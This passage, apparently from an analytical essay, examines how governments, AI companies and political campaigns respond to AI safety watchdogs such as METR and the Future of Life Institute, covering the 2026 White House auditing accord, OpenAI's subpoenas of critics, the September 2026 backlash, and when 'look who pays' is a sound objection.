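The White House accord of September 29, 2026, went further in principle. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

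The signatories gave up little by agreeing to this. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord is voluntary, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense later. The accord also suited the president's policy. Earlier the same day he had promised that the government would not limit AI's development, and outside auditors let him respond to public worry without regulation.

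In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could also meet the December deadline by hiring an ordinary consulting firm. The accord therefore reflects the watchdogs' argument that companies need outside checks, but it doesn't commit anyone to using the watchdogs or believing their findings.

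Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wrote that the accord had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules about who may do the work could bring it business. Her question is still a good one, and anyone can read the accord to see how far it answers it.

Companies also quote watchdogs when the results help them. OpenAI announced o3's score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath test because it was impressive. The technical report OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 summarized METR's conclusion that several of the most serious dangers were unlikely. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's own report. Readers can learn little from a favorable quotation like this unless the company would also have published an unfavorable one.

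News reports can make a watchdog seem more widely accepted than it is. The summary of the Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributes METR's estimate to "an independent monitoring group," but METR's critics dispute that it is independent.

### Political attacks on AI watchdogs

David Sacks's complaint about donor-funded "doomers" was part of a campaign against regulating AI. It implied that lawmakers could ignore the public's fear of AI because donors had manufactured it. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while working at the White House. He denied any conflict of interest. A reader who discounts METR's warnings because of its donors should also discount Sacks's reassurance because of his investments.

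The campaign also had financial backing. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Innovation Council Action, a political group with Sacks's approval, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 elections.

In September 2026, Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called their ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration feared regulation would help China and slower progress would hurt the stock market.

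The administration meanwhile adopted some of the ideas it was attacking. Michael became a vice chair of the White House's AI task force. At its first meeting in October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks, including losing control of models, and assigned Michael to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Officials who reject a group's motives may still think some of its proposals are sensible, or may find that the public expects them to act.

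### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and OpenAI used the case to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticized it. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven had received subpoenas. Most were advocacy groups, but they included the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who owned a rival company, was secretly behind the criticism. The question was fair, because one of the groups, Encode, had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million ten years earlier. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

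OpenAI demanded much more than information about funding. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also asked for private messages about a California AI safety bill. A list of a watchdog's contacts doesn't show who paid it, but fear of being named could stop people from talking to the watchdog. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

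A subpoena can hurt a small group even if its findings are accurate and it has nothing to hide. The group has to pay lawyers and search its records, and Johnston said insurers became reluctant to cover his organization. Donors with secrets of their own may also hesitate to give.

### Who drove the September 2026 backlash?

On September 8, 2026, Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned in a series of tweets that drew 173 million views. Amodei and other company leaders then called for slower development. Within days, many accounts on X were attacking AI safety groups as doomers, extremists or fronts for the industry. METR became a target after Amodei proposed letting it and similar groups into AI companies.

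In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) concludes that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups largely generated and spread these attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR. All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. The accounts included people linked to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and to Leading the Future, a political fund that the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, support.

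The data show that people with an interest in avoiding regulation took an active part in the backlash, but not that they organized it. Johnston searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so he can't tell what share they made up of everyone who posted about AI safety. Thousands of people reacting independently to the same news would also produce a sudden rise. He found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily too, including some on the left who dismissed the fears as hype.

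Some of the accusations predate the backlash. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) alleged hidden funding, though of a broader movement. Nine days after Coxon's resignation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge against groups that warn about AI.

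Johnston also has a stake in the answer. He runs a group that the critics might well target, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it. He acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism. But his tweets and accounts are public, so someone with other sympathies could repeat the search.

In November his group's publication, Model Republic, reported more direct evidence that some posts are advertising. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money over more than a year to share articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers." Few disclosed any payment. This makes it more plausible that some of the September posts were paid for too, but it doesn't show which ones.

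Undisclosed money also supports the safety side. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, gave election funds at least $5.5 million from donors it wouldn't name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Leading the Future names all its own donors, but it finances another group that doesn't. By October the safety funds were a major force in the elections, while Leading the Future reported no new donations in the previous quarter. These are campaign groups, not watchdogs, and neither side's secrecy is evidence about whether METR's measurements are correct.

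### Replies to a safety report card

No company got higher than a C+ in the July or December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and several got a D or worse.

Google DeepMind disputed the evidence in July, telling the *Guardian* that the assessment didn't take all of its safety efforts into account. In December it told Reuters that its safety work would keep pace with its models' abilities, but it neither accepted nor disputed its grade. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy media lies," apparently an automatic response that the company sent to journalists whatever they asked. Several other companies did not respond in time for the story.

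Of these responses, only DeepMind's July complaint could help a reader decide whether a grade was fair. If DeepMind named the work missing from the index, anyone could check whether it existed and how much it should count. The companies could also have pointed to the institute's campaigning. That would be a reasonable objection to how the institute weighs different practices, since an organization that fears extinction may give more weight to plans for preventing it. But it would be little reason to doubt a statement that a company has not published its whistleblowing policy, which takes a few minutes to verify.

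### When "look who pays" is a sound reply

The objection is strongest when hidden evidence forces the public to trust a monitor's judgment, and weak when other people can repeat the work.

| Finding | Can outsiders check it? | Force of "look who pays" |
|---|---|---|
| China is building silos near Hami | Yes, with satellite images that anyone can buy | Weak |
| Airwars' count of civilian deaths | Partly; many local reports are public, but strike records are not | Moderate |
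| The Future of Life Institute's safety grades | The facts mostly, but the weighting is a judgment | Weak for the facts, moderate for the grades |
| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | Only a little; Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence | Strong |
| The Pentagon's count of 21 deaths in Syria in 2019 | Hardly at all | Strong |

Officials often answer a monitor by appealing to data that nobody else can see. They are then asking for the same kind of trust that the monitor asks for, and they usually have more at stake. Townsend complained that Airwars couldn't do the detailed assessments the coalition did. That was true, but partly because the coalition kept the necessary records secret.

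Even when others can repeat the work, its funding deserves some attention until someone with different funders has repeated it. A government deciding whether to send food can't wait months for a second study.

Anyone who dismisses a finding because of who paid for it also has to explain why the finding would suit the payer. FEWS NET's alert plainly didn't suit the US government, which paid for it.

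### What a reaction reveals about the finding

An official reaction is evidence of a kind, but its value depends on whether the finding was welcome. Suppose a reader thinks a finding is as likely to be true as false, and the government has good private data but also cares about its policies. It accepts 90 percent of true findings that suit it and 70 percent of false ones. It accepts only 30 percent of true findings that don't suit it, and 3 percent of false ones. Bayes' rule gives these results:

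| Finding | Probability it is true if the government accepts it | Probability it is true if the government rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 56% | 25% |
| Unwelcome | 91% | 42% |

The most common reactions, accepting a welcome finding and rejecting an unwelcome one, barely change the probability that the finding is true. We learn much more when a government or company admits something damaging or declines to use a convenient claim. General Kehler, for example, declined to endorse Karber's figure of 3,000 Chinese warheads, even though it could have helped him argue for a larger budget.

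The percentages are invented, and responses from a government with poor data would be less informative in every case. But the pattern is a reasonable guide to how the coalition responded to Airwars's reports. Its acceptance of 1,417 civilian deaths is strong evidence that at least about that many people died, while its rejection of thousands of other reported deaths is only weak evidence that they didn't happen.
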